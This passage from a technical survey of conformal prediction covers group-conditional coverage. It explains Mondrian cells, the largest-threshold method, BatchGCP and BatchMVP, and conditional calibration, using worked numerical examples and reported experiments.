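where $\ell_i(t)$ is the loss on calibration example $i$ at threshold $t$, and $n_g$ is the number of calibration examples in the group. The extra $B$ allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If a miss costs 1 and anything else costs 0, this gives the same thresholds as Mondrian conformal prediction.

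Even if every calibration loss is zero, the left side equals $B/(n_g+1)$. So when $n_g+1 < B/\alpha$, no threshold satisfies the condition and the method keeps every answer in the group. This happens when the group has fewer than nine calibration examples for 90% coverage, or fewer than 39 for the disease grades with a loss limit of 0.1.

This failure also affects other rules. Suppose a rule receives eight calibration cases whose true answers all have the lowest possible score, and it returns a threshold that excludes some answers. If we add a ninth case whose true answer scores above that threshold and shuffle all nine, each is equally likely to be the new case. With probability 1/9, the new case is the added one, the rule receives the original eight for calibration, and the prediction set excludes the true answer. The error rate is therefore at least 11.1%, above the permitted 10%. To stay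 within that limit, the rule must keep every answer when it receives those eight cases.

This result covers deterministic rules that use only the cell's own data and are valid for every exchangeable distribution. To extend it to calibration data other than the all-easy sample, Aldirawi and Guo also assume that the rule ignores the order of the examples and that thresholds can take any value in an interval. A rule that meets all these conditions returns the maximum threshold on every possible sample.

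The theorem does not cover randomised rules or methods that borrow data from other cells. For example, with eight calibration examples and continuous scores, a randomised rule can use the largest calibration score as its threshold with probability 0.9 and keep every answer otherwise. Its coverage is $0.9 \times 8/9 + 0.1$, exactly 90%. This satisfies the guarantee, but average coverage is only 88.9% when the rule uses the finite threshold.

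Cell boundaries can be moved to avoid awkward cell sizes when the cells exist to make intervals more informative rather than to protect particular groups. *Mondrian conformal regressors* (Boström and Johansson, 2020) addresses the problem that standard conformal intervals all have the same width. The usual remedy, scaling each interval by the case's estimated difficulty, can produce intervals several times larger than any error in the calibration data. Mondrian regressors instead sort the cases into bins by estimated difficulty and calibrate within each bin. But the widths then change in coarse steps, and a bin may contain an inconvenient number of examples, such as 18 when 19 would be better.

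Their follow-up, *Mondrian Conformal Regressors with Overlapping Categories* (PMLR, *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications*, 2026), lets the difficulty categories overlap, so that each contains exactly the chosen number of examples and interval widths vary more smoothly. Across 33 datasets, the new method ranked better on average for interval size than standard, scaled and non-overlapping Mondrian intervals. The boundaries of groups such as "medical" and "Spanish" can't be adjusted in this way, because the groups' meanings fix them.

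### Overlapping groups and the largest threshold

Splitting overlapping groups into cells also uses data for guarantees that users may not have requested. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023) point out in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* that coverage becomes less reliable when a group is split into many small cells. They use Vovk's bound, which at 95% confidence allows coverage to fall about 6 percentage points below target with 400 calibration examples and about 24 points below with 25.

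Barber and colleagues avoid the split by computing one threshold per group and resolving conflicts in the cautious direction:

1. Choose a minimum share $\delta$ of the population that a group must have to receive protection, and put "everyone" on the list.
2. Drop the groups with clearly too few calibration examples for that share. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.2$, a group needs at least 148.
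3. Compute each remaining group's threshold from all of its members, including those that also belong to other groups. Use a coverage level of $1-\alpha+1/n$ instead of $1-\alpha$, to allow for the small chance of dropping a large enough group by accident.
4. For a new input, use the largest threshold among the groups it belongs to.

The method works because raising a threshold can only add answers to a set. A medical question gets at least the threshold for M, and that threshold alone would cover 90% of medical questions.

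"Everyone" has to be on the list because coverage in overlapping groups doesn't imply coverage overall. If the M only, S only and "both" cells have 200 questions each, with coverage of 80%, 80% and 100%, then coverage is 90% in both M and S, but only 86.7% across the 600 questions.

In the four-cell example, the threshold for everyone is 0.577. For M, half the questions have scores up to 0.6 and the other half have scores up to 1, so a threshold of 0.8 covers all of the first half and 80% of the second, or 90% overall. The threshold for S is also 0.8. The table compares the three approaches, ignoring the small corrections for sample size.

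| | One threshold | One per cell | Largest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither: threshold (coverage) | 0.577 (100%) | 0.36 (90%) | 0.577 (100%) |
| M only | 0.577 (96.2%) | 0.54 (90%) | 0.8 (100%) |
| S only | 0.577 (96.2%) | 0.54 (90%) | 0.8 (100%) |
| Both | 0.577 (57.7%) | 0.9 (90%) | 0.8 (80%) |
| Coverage in M, and in S | 76.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage overall | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Average threshold | 0.577 | 0.54 | 0.711 |

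The largest-threshold method reaches exactly 90% coverage in M and in S, but overall coverage rises to 96% and the sets are the loosest of the three. Questions in "M only" get a threshold of 0.8 when 0.54 would have been enough, because they share a group with harder questions. Deng and colleagues make the same criticism, that the method can be overly conservative when the size of the model's errors varies between inputs. Coverage for medical questions in Spanish is still only 80%, because that cell isn't a listed group and so has no guarantee. Adding it as a fourth group would raise its threshold to 0.9 without changing the other cells' thresholds.

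The number of groups matters less here than it does for cells. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a list of groups by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs from which the groups can pick out every subset. A list of 1,000 groups has a VC dimension of at most 9. As long as this dimension is far below $\delta n/(\log n)^2$, the thresholds are close to those computed from the whole population. But if the groups can pick out every subset of almost any $2n+2$ inputs, no method that guarantees coverage under every exchangeable distribution can do much better than simply raising coverage for everyone.

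Some methods combine the groups less cautiously. Deng and colleagues use a second held-out dataset to learn a rule for combining the group-wise sets. Coverage is only approximate, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples in the group. Other methods sum a contribution from each group to get the threshold, or solve for exact coverage in all groups together.

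### Uniting group-wise sets or calibrating the final set

Aldirawi and Guo extend the largest-threshold idea to groups that depend on the answer and to losses other than misses. For each group, they calibrate a set that can include only candidates that would place the case in that group, and then they take the union of these sets. So each candidate gets the largest threshold among its possible groups. If the groups depend only on the input, this is the rule in step 4 above. A group with too little data gets the maximum threshold, whereas Barber and colleagues would drop it.

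One of their simulations shows that the union needs less data than separate cells. Each case has three yes-or-no labels, so there are eight possible answers. The groups are "first label positive", "second label positive", "third label positive" and "all negative", and the target is 90% coverage. With 100 calibration examples, the union contained 4.59 of the eight answers on average. Giving each answer its own cell increased the average to 6.30, because many cells had too few examples. In the rarest group of interest, the sets missed the true answer in 12.1% of cases with a single threshold, 6.2% with the union, and 0.5% with separate cells.

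The union can still be larger than necessary when the loss is smaller for near misses. Suppose the possible grades are 0, 1 and 2, and the groups are {0, 2} and {1, 2}. If the true grade is 0 and the prediction set for {0, 2} contains only grade 2, the distance to the truth is 2. But the set for the other group may add grade 1, which reduces the distance to 1. Calibration within each group doesn't account for this reduction, so its thresholds are stricter than they need to be.

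Direct calibration accounts for the help by measuring each group's loss on the complete set that the user would receive. It then finds the common threshold that each group needs and applies the largest to everyone. The groupwise guarantee is again exact. An optional first step uses separate data to learn offsets that make the common threshold stricter for some candidates than for others.

Without offsets, direct calibration has no advantage for plain coverage, because a miss counts the same even when the set contains a nearby answer. In the four-cell example, direct calibration would apply a threshold of 0.8 to all 1,000 questions. Coverage would be the same as with the largest-threshold method, but the 400 questions in neither group would get looser sets.

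In the simulations with near-miss losses, direct calibration produced smaller sets than the union. In a three-grade problem with 6,400 examples, the average set size was 2.87 for the union and 2.74 for direct calibration with learned offsets. The difference was larger with eight possible answers and a loss that counted wrong labels. With 25,600 examples, the average size was 1.58 for the union, 1.31 for direct calibration without offsets and 1.16 for direct calibration with them.

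The ranking reversed on a real task, grading diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 in a pool of 2,428 images. The four overlapping groups were grade 0, grades 1 to 3, grades 2 to 4, and grades 3 to 4. Prediction sets had an average size of 2.32 with the union and 2.52 with direct calibration without offsets. Severe cases needed a very high threshold, and direct calibration applied it to every image, which reduced the average loss for healthy eyes to 0.002, well below the limit of 0.1.

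Learning offsets made the results worse. When this step used three quarters of the calibration data, only about 28 severe cases remained for setting the threshold, fewer than the 39 that the barrier requires. Direct calibration then returned sets that averaged 4.99 of the five grades. The union had the same shortage, but it had to include only grades 3 and 4 automatically, and its sets averaged 3.77 grades. Aldirawi and Guo could not confirm that the classifier had never seen these images in training, so the figures describe this pool and may not carry over to new patients.

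## BatchGCP and BatchMVP: multicalibration carried over from means to quantiles

Setting a separate threshold for each cell requires a lot of data, and using the largest group threshold makes the prediction sets too large. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) avoid both problems in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* by correcting a threshold the way multicalibration corrects a probability. A calibrated probability is the mean of an outcome that is either 0 or 1. A threshold with 90% coverage is a quantile, the value that 90% of the true answers' nonconformity scores do not exceed. Much of the theory of multicalibration still holds when the quantile replaces the mean.

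The paper gives two algorithms. BatchGCP (batch group-conditional predictor) corresponds to multiaccuracy and is designed to reach the target coverage in every listed group. BatchMVP (batch multivalid predictor) corresponds to multicalibration and is designed to reach the target coverage in every group at every threshold value. "Batch" means all the calibration data are available in advance, whereas the first work on multivalid coverage dealt with cases that arrive one at a time.

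### Pinball loss

Write $q$ for the target coverage, $s$ for the true answer's score and $t$ for the threshold. The pinball loss is

$$L_q(t,s) = \begin{cases} q\,(s-t) & \text{if } s > t,\\ (1-q)\,(t-s) & \text{if } s \le t. \end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.9$, a threshold that is 0.1 below the score costs 0.09, and one that is 0.1 above it costs only 0.01. A slightly higher threshold adds to the loss at rate $1-q$ for each score it already covers and reduces the loss at rate $q$ for each score it misses. The slope of the average loss is therefore

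$$(1-q)\,\mathbb{P}(s \le t) - q\,\mathbb{P}(s > t) = \mathbb{P}(s \le t) - q,$$

which is coverage minus target. The loss falls as long as coverage is too low, rises once it is too high, and is lowest where coverage equals $q$. Squared error has a slope proportional to the stated probability minus the true frequency, so its minimum is at the mean.

### BatchGCP: one number per group

BatchGCP starts from any threshold function $t_0(x)$, such as a constant, and adds one number $\lambda_g$ for each group that the input belongs to:

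$$t(x) = t_0(x) + \sum_{g:\, x \in g} \lambda_g.$$

BatchGCP then chooses the numbers for all groups together to minimise the average pinball loss. This is a convex problem with one unknown per group, which standard software solves quickly.

The optimum forces exact coverage in each group. Changing $\lambda_g$ moves the threshold only for members of $g$, so the slope of the loss in that direction is

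$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda_g}\,\mathbb{E}[L_q(t(X),s)] = \mathbb{P}(X \in g)\,\big(\mathbb{P}(s \le t(X) \mid X \in g) - q\big).$$

At the minimum every slope is zero, so coverage is $q$ in every listed group, however the groups overlap. Jung and colleagues make the same argument by contradiction. If some group had the wrong coverage, shifting that group's number would lower the loss, so the solution would not be optimal. They assume that scores vary continuously, because with ties there may be no threshold that covers exactly 90%.

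In the example with 1,000 questions, the list consists of everyone, M (medical) and S (Spanish). By symmetry M and S get the same number, so the thresholds are $b$ for questions in neither group, $b+c$ for those in exactly one and $b+2c$ for those in both. Coverage of 90% in M, and overall, requires

$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac{b+c}{0.6} + (b+2c)\Big) = 0.9, \qquad 400\,\frac{b}{0.4} + 400\,\frac{b+c}{0.6} + 200\,(b+2c) = 900.$$

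The solution is $b = 0.345$ and $c = 0.24$.

| Cell | Questions | BatchGCP threshold | Coverage | Threshold for 90% in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 0.345 | 86.25% | 0.36 |
| M only | 200 | 0.585 | 97.5% | 0.54 |
| S only | 200 | 0.585 | 97.5% | 0.54 |
| Both | 200 | 0.825 | 82.5% | 0.9 |

Coverage is exactly 90% for each of the groups Everyone, M and S, and the average threshold is 0.537, compared with 0.711 for the largest-threshold method. But coverage is only 82.5% for medical questions in Spanish. Group M still averages 90% because coverage is 97.5% for its other half, the medical questions not in Spanish.

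BatchGCP guarantees coverage on an intersection of groups only if that intersection is on the list. In this example, a question in one group needs a threshold 0.18 higher than a question in neither, but a question in both needs one 0.54 higher, and a sum of one number per group can't express that. Adding "both" as a fourth group would let BatchGCP reach the right threshold in every cell. But listing every intersection generally leaves too little data in each, which is the problem that made separate cells impractical.

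With finite data, the fitted numbers follow the calibration scores a little too closely, so coverage of new questions tends to fall slightly short. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) presents a variant that includes the new case in the fit and repeats the fit for each candidate answer. For the original algorithm, Jung and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the coverage error that shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data.

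### BatchMVP: coverage at each threshold value

BatchMVP also conditions on the threshold. Its target is the quantile version of the multicalibration definition. Let $\alpha$ be the tolerance, as it was for multicalibration. A threshold function $t$ is approximately quantile multicalibrated if, for every group $g$,

$$\sum_v \mathbb{P}(t(X)=v \mid X \in g)\,\big(q - \mathbb{P}(s \le v \mid t(X)=v,\, X \in g)\big)^2 \le \frac{\alpha}{\mathbb{P}(X \in g)}.$$

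The left side is the group's quantile calibration error, which is the squared gap between target and actual coverage, averaged over the threshold values in use. As with probabilities, the definition allows larger errors for rare groups. It also limits the coverage gap in any single combination of group and threshold to $\sqrt{\alpha/p}$, where $p$ is the share of inputs in that combination. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the limit is 7 percentage points for a combination that contains 20% of the inputs, and 32 points for one that contains 1%.

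The algorithm uses the patching loop of multicalibration, with every threshold rounded to a multiple of $1/K$. The gap $d$ is now the difference between coverage and $q$ in a region of inputs that share a group and a threshold value. Each patch selects the region with the largest $m d^2$, where $m$ is again the region's share of all inputs, and shifts the threshold there by the multiple of $1/K$ that brings coverage closest to $q$. The loop stops when every group is within the tolerance.

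The table shows what happens in the example when the algorithm starts from the single threshold of 0.577, again ignoring rounding.

| Patch | Questions it changes | Threshold | Fall in pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M at 0.577 | 400 (M only, both) | 0.577 to 0.8 | 0.0051 |
| Everyone at 0.577 | 600 (neither, S only) | 0.577 to 0.42 | 0.0041 |
| S at 0.42 | 200 (S only) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.0024 |
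| Everyone at 0.42 | 400 (neither) | 0.42 to 0.36 | 0.0016 |
| S at 0.8 | 200 (both) | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.0010 |
| M at 0.8 | 200 (M only) | 0.8 to 0.54 | 0.0046 |

After six patches, the thresholds are 0.36, 0.54 and 0.9 for questions in zero, one and two groups, and coverage is 90% in every cell. Pinball loss has fallen from 0.0458 to 0.0270. BatchGCP lowers it to 0.0284, which is 93% of the possible reduction. If BatchMVP started from BatchGCP's thresholds, three patches would be enough, because they already separate the easy, middling and hard questions.

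BatchMVP fixed the "both" cell here only because the patches gave that cell its own threshold. Like multicalibration, BatchMVP can miss an unlisted cell when errors cancel out. If one threshold covered 85% of questions in neither group, 100% in M only, 100% in S only and 80% in both, coverage would be exactly 90% overall, within M and within S, so neither algorithm would change anything. A loose tolerance can also leave an unlisted cell uncorrected. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the run in the table would stop after its first patch and leave the "both" cell at 80%, which is worse than BatchGCP's 82.5%.

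### Why the scores must not bunch together

The proof that BatchMVP stops needs an assumption that multicalibration doesn't. Correcting a probability by $d$ in a region containing a share $m$ of the data lowers the squared error by exactly $m d^2$. When the algorithm corrects a threshold, the reduction in pinball loss also depends on how far the threshold has to move. If a fifth of all scores lie just above the current threshold, a tiny shift raises coverage by 20 points and leaves the pinball loss almost unchanged. The algorithm could then make many such corrections without lowering the loss enough to prove that it will stop.

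Jung and colleagues therefore assume that the distribution of scores is $\rho$-Lipschitz. That means that moving the threshold by a distance $h$ changes coverage by at most $\rho h$, for any input. Closing a gap of $d$ then takes a shift of at least $d/\rho$. Over that shift the slope of the loss, which equals the remaining gap, shrinks from $d$ to zero no faster than along a straight line. The fall in loss is at least the area of a triangle with height $d$ and base $d/\rho$, so a patch lowers the loss over all inputs by at least

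$$\frac{m\,d^2}{2\rho}.$$

The bound on the number of rounds follows in three steps. While some group exceeds the tolerance, at least one of its $K+1$ regions has $m d^2 \ge \alpha/(2K)$, so an ideal shift there lowers the loss by at least $\alpha/(4\rho K)$. Rounding the shift to the grid costs at most $\rho/(2K^2)$. With $K = 4\rho^2/\alpha$, the net gain is at least $\alpha^2/(32\rho^3)$ per round. Since scores and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, so does the pinball loss, and the algorithm must stop within

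$$\frac{32\,\rho^3}{\alpha^2}$$

rounds. (Jung and colleagues state this bound for a grid twice as fine, for which the same steps give a limit a third larger.) Like the limit for multicalibration, it doesn't depend on the number of groups. It is also very loose. In the example $\rho$ is 2.5, so a tolerance of 0.001 allows up to 500 million rounds, where six were enough.

Real scores often cluster. For example, a language model that states its confidence only in round figures produces many identical scores. Adding a little random noise to the scores restores continuity, but if the noise is very small, $\rho$ remains very large. Roth shows that the proof needs smoothness only for shifts above a certain size. This matters because any finite dataset has gaps and clusters at a fine enough scale.

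### The experiments

Jung and colleagues compare their two algorithms with ordinary split conformal prediction and with the largest-threshold method of Barber and colleagues, always at a 90% coverage target.

The first test is a simulated regression with 10 binary features and 90 continuous ones. Each binary feature defines two groups, so there are 20 groups and every input belongs to ten of them. The variance of the outcome rises by 1 when the first binary feature is present, by 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. The calibration set has 15,000 examples, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Splitting the data by every combination of the binary features would make 1,024 separate groups with about 15 calibration examples each.

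BatchGCP reached almost exactly 90% coverage in all 20 groups. BatchMVP came within about one percentage point of 90% and needed 46 rounds on average. Split conformal prediction covered too few cases in the noisy groups and too many in the quiet ones. The largest-threshold method covered too many in nearly every group because it gives each input the highest of ten thresholds.

The second test predicts incomes in the ten largest states using the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey from 2018. The groups are the five largest race categories and the two sexes. For each state, Jung and colleagues used 60% of the data to train the model, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits. In California, both algorithms had almost exactly the target coverage in all seven groups, with BatchGCP slightly ahead. Split conformal prediction's coverage was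 too low in some groups and too high in others, and the largest-threshold method generally gave much larger prediction sets. BatchMVP stopped after 10 to 13 rounds in every state, and both algorithms took only seconds.

Conditioning on the threshold helped less than the theory might suggest. BatchMVP had lower quantile calibration error than BatchGCP on the Californian data, but BatchGCP did nearly as well in the simulation, even though it isn't designed to control this error. The noise in that simulation adds up group by group, and BatchGCP's sum of group numbers can roughly follow that pattern. In another simulation with 15 overlapping groups, both algorithms had errors of about 0.001, and BatchMVP's coverage varied less from run to run. For most purposes, BatchGCP seems the sensible first choice because it is simpler and has no grid or tolerance to set.

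Jung and colleagues reported coverage for the listed groups but not for intersections such as women of a particular race, where the four-cell example shows that coverage can fail. They also did not test separate thresholds for each intersection. The seven census groups make only ten cells of race and sex, so separate thresholds might well have been practical with state-sized samples.

The evidence that BatchMVP works at ordinary sample sizes also has to come from experiments, because the theoretical guarantee for new data is far too weak. The quantile calibration error cannot exceed 1, but the paper's bound on it is above 50 for the first simulation's 15,000 examples, 20 groups and 46 rounds, with a tolerance of 0.01 and $\rho$ at its most favourable value of 1.

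BatchMVP's tolerance can leave a group's coverage several points below the target. In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction (BatchMVP)*, a tutorial for the AWS Fortuna library of uncertainty methods, 500 calibration points fall into two disjoint groups and the target is 95%. A standard conformal method covered 100% of the quiet group and 91.2% of the noisy one, while BatchMVP covered 90.4% and 94.8%. The calibration and test data are identical because the tutorial generates them with the same random seed, so sampling noise cannot explain BatchMVP's 4.6-point shortfall in the quiet group. The algorithm stopped with that gap still present in the data it was fitting. Mondrian conformal prediction would have been simpler and safer for two disjoint groups.

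### The two approaches line by line

| | Correcting probabilities | Correcting prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Number adjusted for each input | Stated probability | Threshold |
| What it should equal | Mean of a 0-or-1 outcome | $q$-quantile of the true answer's score |
| Loss | Squared error | Pinball loss |
| Gap to close | Observed frequency minus stated probability | Target coverage minus actual coverage |
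| Correct within each group | Multiaccuracy | Group-conditional coverage (BatchGCP) |
| Correct within each group and at each value | Multicalibration | Multivalid coverage (BatchMVP) |
| Gain from one patch | Exactly $m d^2$ | At least $m d^2/(2\rho)$ |
| Limit on rounds | $4/\alpha^2$ | $32\rho^3/\alpha^2$ |
| Assumption about smoothness | None | Scores must not bunch together |

A single definition covers both columns. In *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2025) call a prediction $f$ calibrated for a loss $\ell$ if no adjustment based on the predicted value alone could reduce the average loss. For a smooth loss this means that the slope averages to zero at every predicted value:

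$$\mathbb{E}\big[\partial \ell(f(X), Y) \mid f(X)\big] = 0.$$

With squared error, the slope is proportional to $f(X) - Y$, and the condition is ordinary calibration. With pinball loss, the slope is $1-q$ when the threshold covers the true answer and $-q$ when it does not, so the condition is coverage of $q$ at every threshold. Requiring the condition within each group gives multicalibration for squared error and multivalid coverage for pinball loss.

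*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) also treats BatchGCP and BatchMVP as special cases of one procedure, which repeatedly fits a correction to the current errors within "buckets" of predictions. BatchGCP puts all predictions into one bucket and fits the group numbers there. BatchMVP makes a bucket for each combination of group and threshold value.

For a user, however, conditioning on the output means something different in multicalibration than in multivalid prediction. Multicalibration makes a stated confidence of 75% accurate among all the cases where the user sees it. Multivalid coverage conditions on the threshold, but the user usually sees only the prediction set. Two questions with the same threshold of 0.54 can have sets of one and four answers, and multivalid coverage doesn't guarantee 90% coverage among the one-answer sets. Each threshold function also has a single coverage target,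 so offering both 80% and 95% sets requires running the algorithm twice.

### Prediction sets from corrected class probabilities

Another approach corrects the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, instead of using thresholds. If those probabilities were the true ones, a system would not need a nonconformity score. It could sort the answers from most to least likely and add them to the set until their probabilities sum to 90%. For four options with probabilities 0.55, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.03, the first two sum to 0.87. Including the third at random 30% of the time adds 0.03 on average, which brings the total to exactly 0.90.

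A model's raw probabilities are rarely accurate enough for this. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, work out which errors matter. They compare anticipated coverage, the total stated probability of the answers in the set, with realised coverage, the rate at which sets contain the truth. If $p_y(X)$ is the stated probability of answer $y$ and $C(X)$ is the set, the average difference is

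$$\sum_y \mathbb{E}\big[\,(p_y(X) - \mathbf{1}\{Y=y\})\;\mathbf{1}\{y \in C(X)\}\,\big].$$

It is zero if each answer's probability is right on average over the cases in which that answer enters the set, which gives $k$ conditions for $k$ possible answers. Full calibration would need a condition for every list of probabilities the model might output, and the number of conditions would grow exponentially with $k$.

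Anticipated and realised coverage agree within a group $g$ if each answer's probability is also right on average over the members of $g$ whose sets include that answer. This adds $k$ conditions per group. Noarov and colleagues impose the same kind of condition for each set size, which gives 90% coverage among one-answer sets, among two-answer sets, and so on. Coverage by set size is closer to what a user can see than coverage at each threshold.

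Multicalibrating each answer's probability separately would not be quite enough for the sort-and-add rule. Whether an option with probability 0.10 enters the set depends on the other options' probabilities, and multicalibration conditions only on the option's own. Separate multicalibration would be enough for a simpler rule that keeps every answer above a fixed probability. Anticipated and realised coverage would then agree in each group, but coverage would vary with the questions instead of staying at 90%.

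One corrected list of answer probabilities can work with several rules for building prediction sets, even if the rules have different coverage targets. Adding up the probabilities in any of these sets gives an estimate of its coverage that is correct on average. Noarov and colleagues prove their guarantees for cases that arrive one at a time, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases. The running time grows with the number of possible answers, so the method suits multiple-choice questions better than free text.

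### A calibrated prediction and an interval together

*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2024) uses the same calibration data to produce a calibrated prediction of a numerical outcome and an interval around it. Among all cases with the same prediction, the average outcome should equal that prediction, and the interval should contain the outcome at least 90% of the time.

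The method builds on the Venn–Abers predictor, which Angelopoulos and colleagues explain for yes-or-no outcomes. This version uses isotonic regression, which replaces the model's predictions with the best non-decreasing step function of them. The outcome of the new case is unknown, so the predictor runs the regression twice, labelling the new case 0 and then 1, and reports the interval between the two results. If the new case falls on a step with 99 calibration cases, 74 of them positive, and adding it doesn't move the edges of the step, the two results are 0.74 and 0.75. With nine calibration cases, seven of them positive, they are 0.70 and 0.80. One of the two fits used the correct label, and exchangeability makes that fit's prediction perfectly calibrated, averaged over possible calibration samples. The width of the interval indicates how uncertain the calibration itself is.

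Self-calibrating conformal prediction extends this to numbers. For a new input $x$ it works through a grid of candidate outcomes $y$:

1. Add the pair $(x, y)$ to the calibration data and fit the isotonic regression.
2. Take the calibration cases that end up on the same step as $x$, and so have the same corrected prediction.
3. Find the 90% quantile of the absolute errors on that step, counting the candidate's own error.
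4. Keep $y$ if its error does not exceed that quantile.

This resembles Mondrian conformal prediction with cases grouped by prediction, except that the group boundaries are estimated from the data. Van der Laan and Alaa prove that coverage is at least 90% given the corrected prediction. A step typically holds on the order of $n^{2/3}$ cases, or about 100 when $n$ is 1,000, so the quantile is fairly stable. The guarantee applies to the corrected prediction from the fit that uses the true outcome. Because that outcome isn't known in advance, this prediction is known only to lie within the reported range, which narrows quickly with more calibration data.

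They tested the method on a US survey of medical expenditure, with 15,656 people and a score for how much each person used health services. Ordinary conformal intervals had the same width for everyone, and Mondrian intervals with a few fixed bins adapted too little. The self-calibrating intervals widened and narrowed with the spread of outcomes, even when the underlying model systematically overestimated. This is because the first step corrects the predictions before the method measures errors.

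In that dataset the spread of outcomes depended mostly on the predicted level, so van der Laan and Alaa suggest that coverage at each prediction may approximate coverage in subgroups that nobody listed. This reasoning fails when two groups share a prediction but differ in difficulty, because the method would give both the same interval width and the harder group would have lower coverage. The method does not take a list of groups, so it combines intervals with ordinary calibration rather than multicalibration. It also adds little when the outcome is whether a model's answer is right, since the only informative sets are then {right} and {wrong}.

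## Conditional calibration: exact coverage for overlapping groups in finite samples

BatchGCP's coverage of new cases tends to fall slightly short of the target. Gibbs and colleagues remove this shortfall by including the new case in the fit. Their method, conditional calibration, guarantees at least the target coverage in every listed group, however the groups overlap and with any number of calibration examples. This coverage is an average over possible calibration samples.

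### Coverage as a set of weighted averages

Exact coverage at every input requires coverage minus its target, weighted by $f(X)$, to average zero for every function $f$. If coverage were too low in some region, an $f$ equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere would make the average negative. Group-conditional coverage requires a zero average only when $f$ is the indicator of a listed group.

If the condition holds for several functions, it also holds for any weighted sum of them. The natural class for a list of groups $\mathcal{G}$ is therefore all sums $\sum_g \beta_g \mathbf{1}\{x \in g\}$, with one free coefficient per group. The indicator for medical questions in Spanish is the product of the indicators for M and S, not a weighted sum of them, so here too that intersection must be listed as a separate group.

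### Adding the new case to the fit

Conditional calibration uses the functions in this class both as weights in the coverage condition and as candidate threshold functions. For a new input $x$, it works as follows.

1. Take a candidate answer $y$ and compute its nonconformity score $s(x,y)$.
2. Add $x$ with this trial score to the $n$ calibration examples.
3. Fit the threshold function $t$ from the class that minimises the average pinball loss over all $n+1$ cases.
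4. Keep $y$ if its score is at most $t(x)$.

If the class contains only constants, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the fitted constant is the 901st smallest of 1,001 scores, including the candidate's, so the method keeps a candidate exactly when its score is no higher than the 901st smallest calibration score.

To see why the method works, suppose the candidate is the true answer. At the minimum, the slope of the pinball loss is zero in the direction of every $f$ in the class, so

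$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} f(X_i)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{S_i \le t(X_i)\} - (1-\alpha)\big) = 0,$$

apart from a small correction for scores that lie exactly on the fitted threshold. The fit treats all $n+1$ cases alike, and they are exchangeable, so the new case's term has the same expected value as this average, namely zero. The argument fails for BatchGCP because its sum contains only the calibration cases.

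Gibbs and colleagues prove that if a candidate passes, so does any candidate with a lower score. This means the method can compute a single cut-off for each input instead of refitting for every candidate. Their software fits one regression to the calibration data and updates it for each new input, which is much faster than refitting from scratch. The system must still keep the calibration data and do some computation for each input, whereas BatchGCP stores one number per group.

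### The finite-sample bound

Write $c$ for the resulting coverage in a listed group and $p$ for the group's share of all inputs. Then

$$0 \;\le\; c - (1-\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,p}.$$

The lower bound holds for any distribution of the scores, even when many scores are identical. The upper bound assumes that scores vary continuously, so a threshold function with $|\mathcal{G}|$ free parameters can pass exactly through at most $|\mathcal{G}|$ of the $n+1$ scores. The method counts all of these as covered, which adds at most $|\mathcal{G}|/(n+1)$ to the average. Dividing this by the group's share gives the bound on excess coverage within the group.

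With three groups, 1,000 calibration examples and a group that makes up 40% of inputs, the excess is at most $3/(1001 \times 0.4)$, or 0.75 percentage points. Coverage for medical questions would be between 90% and 90.75%. With 77 groups and a group that makes up 2% of inputs, the formula gives an excess of up to 385 percentage points, so the upper bound doesn't limit coverage. Coverage is still at least 90%, but the sets might include every answer. The upper bound on coverage would fall below 100% only with more than about 38,500 calibration examples.

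Randomisation removes the excess and gives coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ in every group, even when scores tie. The fit assigns each candidate a number $\eta$, which is $-\alpha$ if the candidate's score is below the fitted threshold, $1-\alpha$ if it is above, and between the two if it equals the threshold. The ordinary version, as implemented, keeps candidates with $\eta < 1-\alpha$. The randomised version draws a number $U$ uniformly between $-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ and keeps candidates with $\eta < U$. With a single threshold, eight calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, a candidate that scores above all eight has $\eta = 0.8$, so it is kept with probability 0.1. This is the randomised rule that gave exactly 90% coverage in a cell of eight. The drawback is that the same question can get different sets on different draws.

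### How much the extra case matters in practice

The correction matters most when there are few examples per group. With disjoint groups of 21 calibration examples each, plain quantile regression uses the 19th smallest score in each group, which covers a new case with probability 19/22, or 86.4%. Including the new case in the regression raises the threshold to the 20th smallest score and coverage to 90.9%.

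Gibbs and colleagues found the same pattern with overlapping groups. In their simulation, each group contained the inputs with a positive value for a particular feature, and they drew 100 calibration datasets for each setting. Plain quantile regression had notably low overall coverage with one group for every 20 calibration examples and with one for every ten. The randomised version of conditional calibration stayed at 90% coverage, and the ordinary version was somewhat above 90%. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) also warns that plain quantile regression struggles to reach even marginal coverage when there are many features.

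In a simulation whose features had no relation to the outcome, adding more features to conditional calibration made the prediction sets longer and widened the worst coverage gap for a given calibration sample, although the gap grew much faster for plain quantile regression. If the function class has as many free parameters as there are cases, the fit passes through every score and the prediction set includes every possible answer.

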